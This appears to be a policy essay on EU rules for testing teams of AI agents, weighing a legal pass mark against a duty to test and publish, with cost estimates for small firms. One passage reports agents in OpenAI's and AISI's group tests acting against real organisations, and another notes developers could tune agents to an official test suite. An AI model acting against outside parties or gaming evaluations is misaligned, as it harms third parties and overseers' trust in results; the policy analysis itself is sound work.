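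Voluntary testing has so far produced little evidence about groups of agents, as the system cards for Opus 5 and Astra illustrate. Voluntary access is also fragile, as AISI found in September.

The main objection to a legal pass mark is that the measures aren't ready. A pass mark needs a score that means roughly the same thing everywhere, but the measured failure rate depends heavily on which LLM judges the results. If the law set a limit of 10%, companies would have an incentive to pick a lenient judge. If the law also fixed an official test suite, developers could tune their agents to it.

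A further objection is that the cost of required testing would weigh most on small firms. Suppose a law required 3,000 runs of a five-agent team after every update, at €2 per agent per run. Each round would cost €30,000, and monthly updates would bring the total to €360,000 a year. That is 18% of revenue for a startup with €2 million in sales, but 0.018% for a company with €2 billion. A rule meant to make agents safer could leave the market to a few large firms, whose agents would then be more likely to share blind spots.

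Exempting small companies would lower that cost. The EU code already lets them give less detail in their reports, and New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a marketplace full of small sellers' agents can fail as badly as one with a few large sellers. It would make more sense to put the duty on model developers and marketplace operators, who are far fewer and can spread the cost over many users. Small sellers would then only need to let the operator test their agents.

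Group tests can also be dangerous, since agents in OpenAI's and AISI's tests acted against real organisations. A government that required large simulations before developers could reliably contain them might cause the kind of incident it wanted to prevent. Governments should therefore set containment standards before they require tests of dangerous abilities.

These objections are much stronger against a pass mark than against a duty to test and publish. A rule could require a developer that sells a model for use in teams of agents to report which groups it tested, how many independent runs it made, what failed and how often its judge was wrong. Regulators could compare methods and set limits later, once they know which results predict incidents. Publication alone wouldn't keep a dangerous system off the market, so the EU would still need its existing rule that developers proceed only if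 systemic risks are acceptable.

The EU could start without a new law by having the AI Office confirm that a model's "expected use context" includes teams of agents when the developer sells the model for that purpose. The experts behind the safety chapter also recommended reviewing the code regularly, for example every two years. The Commission published the code in July 2025, so a review on that schedule would fall in 2027.
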